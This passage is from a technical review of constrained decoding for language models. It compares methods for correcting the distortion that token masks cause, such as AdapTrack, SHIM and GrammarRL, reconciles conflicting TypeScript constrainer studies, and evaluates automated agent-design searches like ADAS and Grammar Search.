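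The mask can't block `matrix`, because `matrix_power` starts with it. The model writes `matrix` and an underscore, then assigns a probability of 99.59% to `rank`. The mask blocks `rank` only at this point, which leaves `power` as the most likely token. As a result, `matrix_power` has a probability of 57.70% under the mask.

AdapTrack starts with the same estimates as ASAp and goes back when they change:

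1. It draws a token and has the constrainer check which tokens could follow.
2. It uses the probability of the illegal ones to lower the estimates for all earlier points in the text.
3. For each earlier token, it compares the new probability $p'$ with the old one, $p$. It keeps the token with probability $p'/p$, and otherwise picks a different one and abandons the text that followed.
4. It repeats these steps until the text is complete.

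In the PyTorch example, the probability of `matrix` falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so AdapTrack keeps it 0.91% of the time. In the design example, the drop in probability appears as soon as the constrainer checks what can follow `StepByStep[5]`. If the model picked that component first, AdapTrack would keep it about 2% of the time.

Every text AdapTrack returns is valid, and the texts it has explored have the right probabilities relative to each other. Branches it hasn't visited still have an estimate of 1, so a single run doesn't reproduce the exact distribution. In the test with 2,000 samples per problem, AdapTrack had a lower divergence than masking on all four datasets, though the difference was very small on one. The samples for each problem shared their estimates, so the result doesn't show how accurate a first draw is.

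The decoding method had a large effect on accuracy when the model knew a function under an outdated name. Li and colleagues used 419 functions from TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, whose current names have an extra prefix. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave the correct current name in 5.97% of cases without a mask, 10.98% with one and 50.60% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 pieces of real code from GitHub, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B's accuracy was 21.7% without a mask, 35.6% with one and 49.3% with AdapTrack.

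Gains on general programming tasks were smaller. With the type constrainer of Mündler and colleagues, AdapTrack raised Qwen2.5 Coder's score on the HumanEval benchmark from 64.15% to 69.18%. In a few cases it did worse than unconstrained decoding. Li and colleagues attribute this to limitations of the constrainer, since a constrainer that rejects valid programs causes a bias that backtracking can't remove.

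AdapTrack needed about 20% more model calls than masking for the old function names and 60% more for the new ones. Going back at most two to eight tokens was enough for most of the gain. The constrainer may be the larger obstacle, because AdapTrack has to check whether many possible next tokens are valid, not just the one it draws. With the type constrainer, Li and colleagues had to limit the check to the most likely tokens and treat the rest as invalid.

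### A correction based on the parser

Özgü and colleagues move the work to a preparation step. Their system, SHIM, estimates $c$ from information that the masking engine already has: the state of the parser, the state of the lexer and the candidate token. The preparation has three steps:

1. The model writes 1,000 texts for a grammar without a mask.
2. For each token in these texts, SHIM records the two states and the token, along with whether the finished text was valid.
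3. A small model learns to predict validity from these records. One version is a logistic regression, and another is a neural network with two small hidden layers.

During decoding, SHIM adds the logarithm of the predicted chance to each allowed token's score before the softmax. This multiplies the token's probability by the prediction, as the exact formula requires. The mask still removes all illegal tokens, so a bad prediction can't make the output invalid.

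SHIM's predictions are not guaranteed to be accurate, though, because two texts can leave the parser in the same state even if the model would continue them very differently, and SHIM cannot distinguish them. It also needs some valid texts to learn from. In the design example, about 500 of the 1,000 texts would start with `StepByStep[5]`, and about five of those would be valid. For the bracket strings of Nie and colleagues, all 1,000 would almost certainly be invalid.

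Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers:

| Method | Average KL divergence | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with SynCode | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |

The logistic regression was closer to the exact distribution than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It was also slightly faster, probably because it avoided choices that force a long ending. Fitting the regression took at most five minutes per grammar. In a smaller test on four database queries, it beat masking on three and lost on the fourth, the only one that joined two tables.

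These divergences cover only valid texts that the model wrote without a mask. If masking gives a high probability to a valid text that the model otherwise almost never writes, that text is probably missing from the sample, and so from the measure. The figures may therefore understate the distortion from masking and any distortion that remains with SHIM.

SHIM would suit a stable component library, since it needs to be prepared only once for all later designs. Adding a component would change which texts are valid, so the predictor would need to be fitted again.

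### Training the model under the mask

*GrammarRL* trains the model instead of changing the decoding, and the training needs no correct answers. For each training input, the model writes three outputs under the mask, and a search for likely outputs supplies a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then gives each output two rewards: a direct reward, which is the probability of the output given the input, and a reverse reward, which is the probability of the input given the output. Training raises the probability of each output that scores above the average of the other three, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

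The scores use unmasked probabilities. `matrix_power` looks likely under the mask, but it is a poor output, with an unmasked probability of 0.20%.

The paper tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on translating English into a written form of sign language, classifying scientific abstracts and finding names in text. The trained models scored an average of 9.8 points higher than the untrained models under the same mask. Decoding takes no more computation than before, but the models must be trained again whenever the grammar changes.

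The method's reverse reward is designed to favour outputs that preserve information from the input, even if the original model would rarely write them. The method is not designed or guaranteed to reproduce the original model's conditional distribution.

### Faithful samples and better designs

Results in *GrammarRL* show that likelihood alone is a poor goal. When the smallest model was trained only on the direct reward, its classification score fell from 0.384 to 0.288, which is lower than the untrained model's score. The paper also tested importance sampling, which draws ten outputs and reweights them to correct the mask's bias. This version also favored outputs that preserve the input. It improved scores on two tasks but lowered the translation score from 0.339 to 0.302.

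The exact conditional distribution keeps the model's relative probabilities for valid designs, whether or not they favor the better ones. In the design example, 98.9% of its designs start with a single reasoner. Suppose that such designs solve 60% of tasks and that five reasoners with a voter solve 70%. Masking then gives an average of 65%, while exact conditioning gives 60.1%. The distortion from masking happens to help here because the model often makes mistakes after the better first component. In the PyTorch example, the distortion does harm because the higher probability the model gives `linalg.matrix_rank` over `matrix_power` reflects what the code needs.

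A system that can run its designs could include their scores in the formula. If $c$ becomes the expected score of the finished design, with invalid designs scoring zero, each design's probability is proportional to the model's probability times its score. With the numbers above, this raises the share of the five-reasoner designs only from 1.1% to 1.3%, because the model's probabilities for the designs differ far more than their scores do. FlowMAS's basic target is to sample in proportion to the score alone, which would give the five-reasoner design 54% in a choice between one design of each kind. That target ignores the model's probabilities, even where they reflect useful knowledge.

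## Experiments on program code

Distortion can help or harm, so only experiments can show how a mask affects task correctness. Program code suits such experiments because unit tests can check whether a program does its job. Two studies tested the same TypeScript type constrainer on the same models and disagreed on whether it made programs more or less correct.

### Constraining only the programs that failed

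Mündler and colleagues used TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with unit tests. They tested the model on synthesis, translation and repair. In synthesis, the model wrote a function from a description and a header. In translation, it converted a Python function to TypeScript. In repair, it had to fix a program that did not compile, using the compiler's error message.

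The experiments covered six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters at temperature 1. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and near zero the model almost always picks its most probable token. In synthesis, the type constraint cut compilation errors by an average of 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. A perfect syntax constraint would have removed only an estimated 9% and 5%, because most of the errors were type errors.

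The share of programs that passed all their tests rose much less. In synthesis and translation, the average relative gain ranged from 3.5% to 5.5% across tasks and benchmarks. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval synthesis, the score rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. The average gain in repair was 37%, partly because models without the constraint often failed to fix the error. The constraint raised the median time per synthesis task by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

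Besides functions used before their declaration, the constrainer does not support enums, user-defined classes or destructuring assignments such as `[x, y] = z`. To estimate what a constrainer with full TypeScript support would achieve, Mündler and colleagues kept every unconstrained program that compiled and used constrained decoding only for the others. This is reasonable because a complete constrainer would never reject a token in a program that compiles.

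Under this rule, however, the constraint cannot lower the score, because the programs it replaces don't compile and would fail their tests anyway. Qwen2.5 wrote 636 HumanEval programs, of which 17 did not compile. Replacing those 17 added about 14 correct programs.

The rule may also give failed programs a second attempt, which could help even without a constraint. At Qwen2.5's average pass rate of 79.6%, 13 or 14 of the 17 would have passed on an unconstrained second attempt. That estimate is probably too high, since programs may fail to compile more often on hard tasks. The study has no comparison with an unconstrained second attempt.

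### Constraining every program

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) ran the same constrainer on the same six models, but applied it to every program from the first token. They used ten random seeds and temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and generated about 57,000 programs for HumanEval. On MBPP, they tested only the weakest and strongest models. They studied synthesis but not translation or repair.

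Unconstrained decoding scored higher in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. For Qwen2.5 on HumanEval at temperature 0.1, 82.3% of the unconstrained programs passed their tests, compared with 72.3% of the constrained ones.

The two studies can be compared directly on HumanEval synthesis at temperature 1. These are the percentages of programs that passed, with the 2025 results from Mündler and colleagues and the 2026 results from Biagiola and colleagues:

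| Model | Unconstrained (2025) | Constrained after a failure (2025) | Unconstrained (2026) | Always constrained (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 61.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 39.4 |

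The unconstrained scores differ by at most 2.6 points, so the conflict comes from the constrained runs. Most differences in the set-up can't explain it:

- **Budget.** Both studies stopped a program after 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds.
- **Timeouts.** Both kept the partial program, which will normally fail its tests.
- **Metric.** Both counted the share of programs that passed all unit tests on a single attempt.
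- **Seeds.** Mündler and colleagues used four for HumanEval and one for MBPP. More seeds make the later results less noisy, but noise would not push all 24 comparisons in one direction.
- **Temperature.** For five of the six models, the loss on HumanEval was larger at 0.1 than at 1.0, but it was present at both.

The remaining difference between the studies, which programs ran under the constraint, is enough to reconcile their results. In the later study, 98.1% of the HumanEval programs that Qwen2.5 wrote without the constraint at temperature 0.1 compiled. The earlier study's rule would replace only the other 1.9%, so the score would have to lie between 82.3% and 84.2%. Mündler and colleagues estimated the effect of a complete constrainer, while Biagiola and colleagues measured the effect of the existing, incomplete one.

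### A refusal in the middle of a name

To measure how incomplete the constrainer is, Biagiola and colleagues collected the HumanEval programs that Gemma 2 2B generated without constraints and that compiled. The constrainer rejected 982 of these 4,231 programs, or 23%.

One of them counts the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. In shortened form, it looks like this:

```
function even_odd_palindrome(n: number): [number, number] {
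  …
    if (isPalindrome(i) && i % 2 === 0) evenCount++;
  …
}
function isPalindrome(num: number): boolean { … }
```

TypeScript allows code to call a function before defining it, but the constrainer rejects such forward references. When the model starts to write `isPalindrome`, the constrainer accepts the letters `is` because the built-in function `isNaN` also starts with them. It then rejects the rest of the name, and under the constraint, the model completes it as `isNaN`. The model then defines a helper called `isN`, which the program never calls. The program type-checks but gives wrong answers. In other runs, the forced `isNaN` made the model repeat the same text until the budget ran out.

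The model could have avoided the problem by defining the helper inside the main function, before the loop. But it had no indication that this was necessary until the refusal, when it was too late. It also can't define the helper above the main function, because the benchmark supplies that function's header.

A constrainer like this can fix few of a strong model's errors but can block many correct programs. Only 1.9% of Qwen2.5's HumanEval programs failed to compile at temperature 0.1, so the constraint could have raised the score by at most 1.9 points. In 40 of the 159 tasks (25%), the constrainer rejected all ten of the solutions that Biagiola and colleagues checked. The score fell by only ten points, which suggests that the model still found another correct program in many of these tasks.

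Incompleteness may not account for the whole loss. Of the ten points Qwen2.5 lost, 7.2 came from programs that did not compile and 2.8 from programs that compiled but gave wrong results. Only 3.5% of the constrained runs exceeded the budget, too few to explain the 7.2 points. Biagiola and colleagues also mention that the constrainer crashed, which a more reliable implementation would avoid while accepting the same set of programs.

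They also measured the probability the model assigned to each program. At temperature 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less likely than the unconstrained ones in 22% of tasks on average. For Gemma 2 2B, the difference disappeared on tasks that both methods solved. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because even a complete constrainer makes the model produce tokens it would not otherwise have produced. The 982 refusals are more direct evidence for it.

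### Model, target and constrainer

Biagiola and colleagues explain their results in terms of three sets of programs:

- $L_M$, the model language, contains the programs that the model writes with more than a negligible probability.
- $L_T$, the target language, contains the programs that are valid, such as everything the TypeScript compiler accepts.
- $L_C$, the constrained language, contains the programs that the constrainer allows.

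They define alignment as the share of all these programs that belong to all three sets:

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{|L_M \cap L_C \cap L_T|}{|L_M \cup L_C \cup L_T|}$$

TypeScript has infinitely many valid programs, so this ratio is hard to use as a number. The experiments instead use the share of a model's programs that pass the constrainer.

The sets are more useful for locating the problem. The `isPalindrome` program is in $L_M$ and $L_T$ but not in $L_C$. If the model never wrote such programs, the constrainer's gaps would do no harm. For example, a constrainer that supports only Java 8 is incomplete for Java 25, but this doesn't matter if the model learned only Java 8. A complete constrainer may instead allow invalid programs, which do harm only if the model writes them.

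Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Decoding* that masking never makes an allowed text less likely. Masking therefore cannot lower accuracy if it allows the correct answer and the prompt, expected output format and preceding reasoning stay the same.

Their proof has one correct answer, but the argument extends to tasks with many correct programs. Let $K$ be the set of correct programs, $p$ the model's distribution and $q$ the masked one. The change in the chance of a correct program is

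$$q(K) - p(K) = \sum_{y \in K \cap L_C} \bigl(q(y) - p(y)\bigr) \;-\; p(K \setminus L_C)$$

The sum, which is never negative, is the gain from moving probability to correct programs that the constrainer allows. The last term is the probability that the model would have written a correct program that the constrainer rejects. If the constrainer is complete, this term is zero and masking can't reduce correctness. If it is incomplete, masking reduces correctness when the last term is larger than the sum.

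The formula doesn't account for time limits. Even a complete constrainer could lower a measured score if it is so slow that good programs time out.

### Training the model to avoid refusals

One way to reduce the last term is to train the model to rarely write code that the constrainer rejects. Biagiola and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B. They selected the tasks on which none of ten solutions passed the constrainer, about a quarter of each benchmark. For each task, the model being trained wrote groups of eight programs, and training favoured those that the constrainer accepted. The reward did not depend on whether a program solved its task.

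These are the percentages of programs that passed their tests before and after training, at temperature 0.1:

| Model and benchmark | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 32.0 → 32.1 | 35.7 → 32.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 44.9 → 46.6 | 50.4 → 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 72.3 → 77.6 | 82.3 → 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 70.1 → 76.3 | 79.5 → 80.1 |

The constrainer would accept 92% of unconstrained HumanEval programs, up from 72%. Qwen2.5 recovered about half of its loss on HumanEval. For Gemma, the gap between constrained and unconstrained HumanEval scores nearly closed, but only because the unconstrained score fell, probably because the training reward also gives credit to programs with correct types but wrong results.

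Even after training, constrained decoding never beat the original model without a constraint. The training tasks also came from the benchmarks used for the final test, so the gains might be smaller on new tasks.

### A complete grammar and four damaged ones

The other remedy is a better constrainer. A complete one for TypeScript isn't yet feasible, so Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple format for configuration files. They wrote a grammar that allows every valid TOML document, then made four incomplete versions, each with one feature removed. Each of the 100 tasks supplied a schema and instructions, and the model had to write the matching document within 512 tokens and 60 seconds. They tested three models at temperature 0.1, including the newer Qwen3-Coder-Next with 80 billion parameters.

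The table gives the percentage of documents that exactly matched the reference:

| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No dotted keys | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before `=` | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

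The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because about 41% of the documents that model wrote without constraints were invalid. Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never made a syntax error, so the grammar had little to fix.

The grammar allows conflicting keys, which TOML forbids. Without a constraint, Qwen2.5 wrote 102 invalid documents in 1,000 attempts, and 66 of them had conflicting keys. With the complete grammar, 6.6% of its documents were still invalid.

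The damaged grammars show that the number of documents excluded is a poor guide to how much a model's score drops. Banning dotted keys such as `a.b = 1` removes a whole construct, yet no model did noticeably worse. Banning the space before the equals sign leaves every document's content expressible, since `foo= 1` means the same as `foo = 1`, but it reduced Qwen3-Coder-Next's score by 97%. Nearly all of that model's runs went over budget, most by exceeding the 60-second limit.

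Surprisingly, two of the three models did better when the grammar banned all optional spaces than when it banned only this one, possibly because `foo=1` is a common style that a model can copy from its own earlier lines, whereas `foo= 1` is rare. Whether or not this is the reason, a constrainer must accept the spelling that the model is most likely to write, even when another spelling has the same meaning.

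### Refusing a token or checking later

Biagiola and colleagues advise designers who can't have both soundness and completeness to put soundness first, because only a sound constrainer guarantees valid output. Their own experiments give a reason to put completeness first. The TypeScript constrainer, which is mostly sound but incomplete, did harm, while the TOML grammar, which is complete but allows conflicting keys, helped. If an ordinary checker can test the finished text, an invalid program that gets through causes one failed attempt, while a wrongly refused token can ruin an attempt that would have succeeded.

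Nagy and colleagues built a second type constrainer for a subset of TypeScript. It accepts a superset of the well-typed programs, mainly because it limits the size of the types it considers.

*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) enforces safety rules for C, such as never dividing by zero. If a function receives a number `num` and the model writes `16 / num`, the system allows the division only if the earlier code guarantees that `num` isn't zero. An external solver, a program that decides logical formulas, must prove this. The constrainer is sound and complete if the solver always finds the answer, but real solvers sometimes can't decide. *AGDecode* leaves open whether the system then rejects the token, which may block a correct program, or lets the model continue and settles the question later.

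A system can also use the rule that Mündler and colleagues used for scoring. It lets the model write freely, compiles the result and turns on the constraint only if the program fails to compile. Qwen2.5 would have needed the constraint for fewer than 3% of its HumanEval programs.

### Tests on newer models

The six models in the TypeScript experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and none has more than 34 billion parameters. Stronger models make fewer type errors on short functions, so a constraint can help them less, but the harm from wrongly rejecting valid code may not shrink. With the constraint, Qwen2.5, the best of the six, lost the most on HumanEval at temperature 0.1. Harder languages leave more room for improvement. Mündler and colleagues cite compilation error rates in Rust of 18% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 39% for DeepSeek R1, though both models are now old too.

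Nguyen and colleagues tested newer models, including six from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families with up to 9 billion parameters, on a reasoning task that required joining the last letters of several names. Each model first reasoned freely, and a second step extracted the answer with or without a constraint. With the same reasoning and prompt, the constraint raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for all six. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to changes in the prompt and output format that came with the constraint. That explanation doesn't apply to the TypeScript results, where both methods had the same task and format.

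Zhang and colleagues tested a system that limits each reference to names that exist at that point, using models with 0.6 to 236 billion parameters. The share of database queries that returned the right result rose from 76% to 100%. When the model could write any identifier as a column name, all 90 queries in one set named a column that did not exist. In such a case, a mask can prevent many errors with little risk of causing new ones, because it removes only names that would have failed. The extra work reduced throughput by 11 to 18% compared with XGrammar.

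### Small languages for agent designs

None of these experiments used agent designs, but they suggest that the choice of notation matters. A constrainer for designs written as general-purpose code would have the same gaps as one for TypeScript. The component grammar of Singh and colleagues needs only three states, so a constrainer can allow every valid design and nothing else. Masking is then at least as likely to produce a good design as a single unmasked attempt, as long as limits on length and time don't interfere. Retrying without a mask until a design is valid could still do better, because it preserves the relative probabilities the model gives to valid designs.

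Models have rarely seen a new design notation in training, so they probably make more mistakes in it than in TypeScript. sLua, the small game-scripting language, was also new to the models, and its constrainer is designed to allow every correct program. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder with and without the constraint, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without it, on eight prompts with ten runs each. The constrained model had the highest success rate and the best scores overall. When each model could also correct a failed script, Claude produced slightly more results in the top score range, 38 against 33. Claude also awarded the scores, and the study did not run unit tests, so this is weaker evidence of correctness than the TypeScript results.

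Even for a small notation, a constrainer can block what the model tends to write. A mask for `StepByStep[5] ⇒ MajorityVoter` that forbids the space before the arrow would repeat the TOML mistake. A mask that requires nodes before edges would cause trouble for a model that tends to start with the edges, unless the prompt makes the order clear.

Designers can check for such problems before they turn the mask on. They can have the model write a few hundred designs without the mask, keep those that the real validator accepts, and measure what share of them the constrainer rejects. For Gemma 2 2B and the TypeScript constrainer, that share was 23%.

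## Experiments on searching for agent systems

Most experiments on agent designs are searches. A program proposes a few dozen designs, runs each on sample tasks with known answers and keeps the one that scores best. Some search programs let a language model write any code, while others accept only designs from a restricted set. The two kinds of program usually differ in other ways too, so comparing their best designs rarely shows whether the restriction helps or hurts.

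### The argument for writing agents as code

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) argues for free-form search. It splits any search method into a search space (the set of designs the method can represent), a search algorithm and an evaluation function. A search over prompts alone can't produce a new workflow. Python is Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation, so a space of Python programs contains every possible agent system, including those built from components nobody has listed.

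In computer vision, learned features replaced features that people designed by hand. Hu and colleagues expect the same to happen to hand-designed agents. A more practical argument for searching in code is that language models have had extensive training on it. A search in a custom notation, such as a special graph format, can't draw on that training and may be much less efficient.

The argument from Turing completeness concerns what the space contains, and a search with 30 attempts sees very little of it. Hu and colleagues concede that writing everything from scratch would be inefficient. They therefore supply a framework of fewer than 100 lines with functions for tasks such as calling a model and formatting a prompt. The designer only has to write one function, `forward`, which takes a task and returns an answer. Their algorithm, which later papers usually call ADAS, works as follows:

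1. An archive starts with hand-designed agents, such as self-consistency and debate.
2. A language model reads the archive, describes a new idea and writes it as code.
3. The model reviews its design twice to make sure that it is new.
4. The system runs the design on validation tasks. If the code fails, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it.
5. The design and its score join the archive, and the process repeats from step 2.

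### What the free-form search found

In the main experiments GPT-4 wrote the designs and the weaker GPT-3.5 ran them, with 30 iterations per benchmark. The table compares the best design from each search with the best of seven hand-designed agents and with a search that changes only the prompt:

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt-only search | Free-form search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP, F1 score) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
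| Maths in several languages (MGSM, %) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU, %) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA, %) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks are large. On the other two, the confidence intervals overlap.

Another experiment used small puzzles from ARC, a test where the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. In the third iteration, the designer had several reasoners answer in parallel, refined their answers and combined the best ones. Singh and colleagues' grammar can express something close to this as `StepByStep[5] ⇒ MultiSelfCritic[5] ⇒ Consensus`. Later iterations introduced more varied feedback, then experts that each judge one trait, such as simplicity, then simulated human feedback. The best design combined all three, but the grammar has no component for any of them.

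This design solved 13.7% of the puzzles, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-designed agent. The test had only 60 questions, so the intervals around these figures are wide and overlap. Hu and colleagues moved another design from the same search to GPT-4, where it solved 37.0%, compared with 23.0% for the best hand-designed agent.

### Random sampling from a small grammar

Singh and colleagues argue that free-form search wastes much of its effort on broken or needlessly complicated programs. In their tests, the average ADAS design was 8,612 characters long, about twice as long as the average design from their grammar. On average, each new ADAS design was 524 characters longer than the previous one, compared with 33 characters for the grammar.

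Grammar Search builds designs by applying the grammar's rules at random instead of asking a language model, and it doesn't learn from the scores. Random choices rarely reach components deep in the grammar, so it picks the components it has targeted least often and keeps drawing designs until one contains them.

The comparison included ADAS and AFlow, which revises whole workflows written in Python and uses a tree search to decide which one to revise next. For these two methods, gpt-4.1-mini wrote the designs. Two other models ran the designs from all methods. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, on five test sets from mathematics and question answering:

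| Method | Run by gpt-4o-mini | Run by gemini-2.0-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, designed by hand | 53.6 | 66.4 |
| AFlow | 52.5 | 66.3 |
| ADAS | 54.2 | 67.1 |
| Grammar Search | 55.0 | 68.1 |

Grammar Search had the highest score of the three automatic methods in seven of the ten combinations of test set and model. Its average lead over ADAS was only 0.8 and 1.0 points. Singh and colleagues' standard deviations come from testing the same winning design many times, so they don't measure how much the score would change if the search were run again, which could easily be a point.

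Even a tie would be notable, since a sampler with no knowledge of agents kept up with a language model that could read earlier results. The best designs it found were all similar:

```
AIME:      StepByStep[5] ⇒ Debate[2] ⇒ Debate[2] ⇒ MajorityVoter
GPQA:      StepByStep[5] ⇒ MultiSelfCritic[5] ⇒ Debate[2] ⇒ Consensus
MATH:      StepByStep[5] ⇒ Debate[2] ⇒ Consensus
MMLU-Pro:  StepByStep[5] ⇒ Debate[2] ⇒ MajorityVoter ⇒ RoleBased[1] ⇒ StepByStep[1]
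```

Each starts with five parallel reasoners and includes a debate. The winner on MATH is the hand-designed debate without the assigned roles.

### What counts as valid

Of the ADAS designs, 23% counted as invalid because they failed to run or scored zero on the validation tasks. Every design from Grammar Search ran and scored above zero, but the grammar guarantees only that the components come in a permitted order. Whether the code runs depends on the quality of the code in each component, and no grammar can guarantee a score above zero.

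A design that gives readable answers to multiple-choice questions will almost always get some right by chance, so a score of zero probably means that the grader couldn't read its answers.

A valid component can also work badly. In the published code, `MajorityVoter` prompts a language model to find the most frequent answer and copy it out, rather than counting the answers itself. The model may pick the wrong one.

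### Recomputing the savings

Testing a design on 160 problems, five times each, accounts for nearly all the cost of these searches. The average costs per design with gpt-4o-mini were:

| | ADAS, valid design | ADAS, invalid design | Grammar Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the design | $0.06 | $0.25 | $0.00 |
| Testing it | $10.19 | $0.96 | $8.37 |
| Total | $10.25 | $1.21 | $8.37 |

Singh and colleagues report a saving of about 18% ($8.37 compared with $10.25). In an earlier version of the paper, they reported 12%, although the table had the same figures.

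Neither percentage includes the cost of the invalid designs ADAS produces. It produces about 0.3 of them for every valid design, which adds $0.36 and brings the cost of a valid design to $10.61. With this cost included, the grammar saves 21%.

Grammar Search's saving disappears if both methods get the same number of attempts. An invalid design costs little because it usually fails early, so the average ADAS attempt costs only $8.17. Thirty ADAS attempts cost about $245 and produce 23 valid designs, while thirty Grammar Search attempts cost about $251 and produce 30.

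Avoiding invalid designs also accounts for only $0.36 of the $2.24 saved per valid design. Another $0.06 comes from writing the code, and the remaining $1.82 comes from the lower cost of running the grammar's designs, which are simpler.

The two methods may not have made the same number of attempts. Singh and colleagues state that both ran for 30 iterations and evaluated a similar number of valid designs. However, the simplified code in their appendix tests one design for each of the least-targeted components in every iteration. All nine components remain tied under this procedure, so it would test nine designs per iteration and 270 in total. If the real program worked this way, Grammar Search had far more designs to choose from, which could explain a lead of one point. A whole search would also cost about nine times as much.

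### Rules, components and sampling

Grammar Search and ADAS differ in more than the constraint. Grammar Search draws designs at random and builds them by joining tested pieces of code with fixed prompts, while ADAS uses a language model to write new code and prompts for each design. Any of these differences could have produced the result.

The sampling method seems to matter little within the grammar. Adjusting the sampling to cover every component raised the average validation accuracy of the best designs from 54.0% to 54.5%. Singh and colleagues also tried two more sophisticated methods, Thompson sampling and Monte Carlo tree search, and found no improvement. But random sampling may still have an advantage over a language model that keeps elaborating its earlier ideas. On average, ADAS found its best design after 3 iterations and did not improve on it later, while Grammar Search found its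 best after 11.5.

An experiment could separate the effect of the grammar's rules from that of the components by allowing the same nine components to be joined in any order. Most such sequences break the rules, so a random sampler would do badly, but a language model might follow most of the rules unaided. Running that model with and without a mask that enforces the rules would measure the effect of constrained decoding. The paper has no such test. Its results support using a small library of tested components, but they don't show how much the grammar contributes.

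### Graphs and Python with the same model

The comparison between *MermaidFlow* and AFlow is closer to a controlled experiment, because gpt-4o-mini both designed and ran the workflows. In MermaidFlow, the model writes a typed graph first, whereas in AFlow it edits Python directly. Both searches ran for 20 rounds. These are the percentages of test problems solved, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | Single model call | ADAS | AFlow | MermaidFlow |
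|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.6 | 88.4 | 90.1 | 92.4 |
| MATH (hard problems) | 46.3 | 43.2 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 87.5 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| MBPP (code) | 70.3 | 77.1 | 81.7 | 82.3 |

MermaidFlow beats AFlow by an average of 2.1 points. The paper attributes this lead to the search space, since only about half of AFlow's attempts produced code that ran, compared with over 90% for MermaidFlow. At those rates, 20 rounds would give AFlow about 10 working designs to choose from and MermaidFlow at least 18. Giving AFlow 40 rounds would show whether this difference explains the lead, but the paper doesn't test this.

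The methods also search differently, since MermaidFlow drafts four candidates per round. No experiment removes only the checker, so the effect of the rules cannot be separated from the effects of the extra drafts, the model that judges them and the retries after a failed check.

*MermaidFlow*'s baseline scores are also hard to reconcile with those in *Grammar Search*. Both papers used gpt-4o-mini on 486 of the hardest MATH problems, following AFlow's selection. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 46.4% in one paper and 61.7% in the other. ADAS was 3.2 points below that baseline in *MermaidFlow* and 4.9 points above it in *Grammar Search*. The grading may explain part of the gap, since *Grammar Search* used GPT-5 to judge whether answers that didn't match exactly were equivalent. The set-up changed the scores more than any choice of search method did, so only comparisons within one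 paper are useful.

A stronger designer improved MermaidFlow's results. When GPT-4o wrote the graphs and gpt-4o-mini still ran them, the score rose from 92.9% to 94.7% on HumanEval and from 92.4% to 93.9% on GSM8K. There is no matching test for AFlow. A stronger model would probably also write Python that fails less often, which would reduce the advantage of a checked notation. The failure rates of 23% for ADAS and about 50% for AFlow come from the small models gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4o-mini, so they are weak evidence of how often a more capable designer's code would fail.

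### Restricted methods at both ends of the ranking

Lu and colleagues used newer models to compare MoFlow, which builds workflows from a list of permitted edits, with six other methods. They scored workflows on accuracy, cost, latency, robustness to rephrased questions and consistency across runs, and combined the five scores using hypervolume. Each workflow is a point in five-dimensional space, and the hypervolume is the volume of all points that are no worse than a fixed bad result and that at least one workflow in the set matches or beats on all five scores. A set has a high hypervolume if it contains good workflows for many different priorities.

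All the methods used GPT-5 Mini, and the scores are averages over six benchmarks:

| Method | How it makes a design | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| MoFlow, offline version | permitted edits, with predicted scores | 24.43 |
| MoFlow, online version | permitted edits, with executed workflows | 24.02 |
| ADAS | free-form code | 21.66 |
| EvoMAS | changes and combines configurations | 21.63 |
| AFlow | revisions of whole workflows in code | 20.42 |
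| MaAS | samples from a learned distribution | 17.85 |
| FlowSteer | single edits, each checked by a program | 13.66 |
| SkillFlow | step-by-step use of learned skills | 10.19 |

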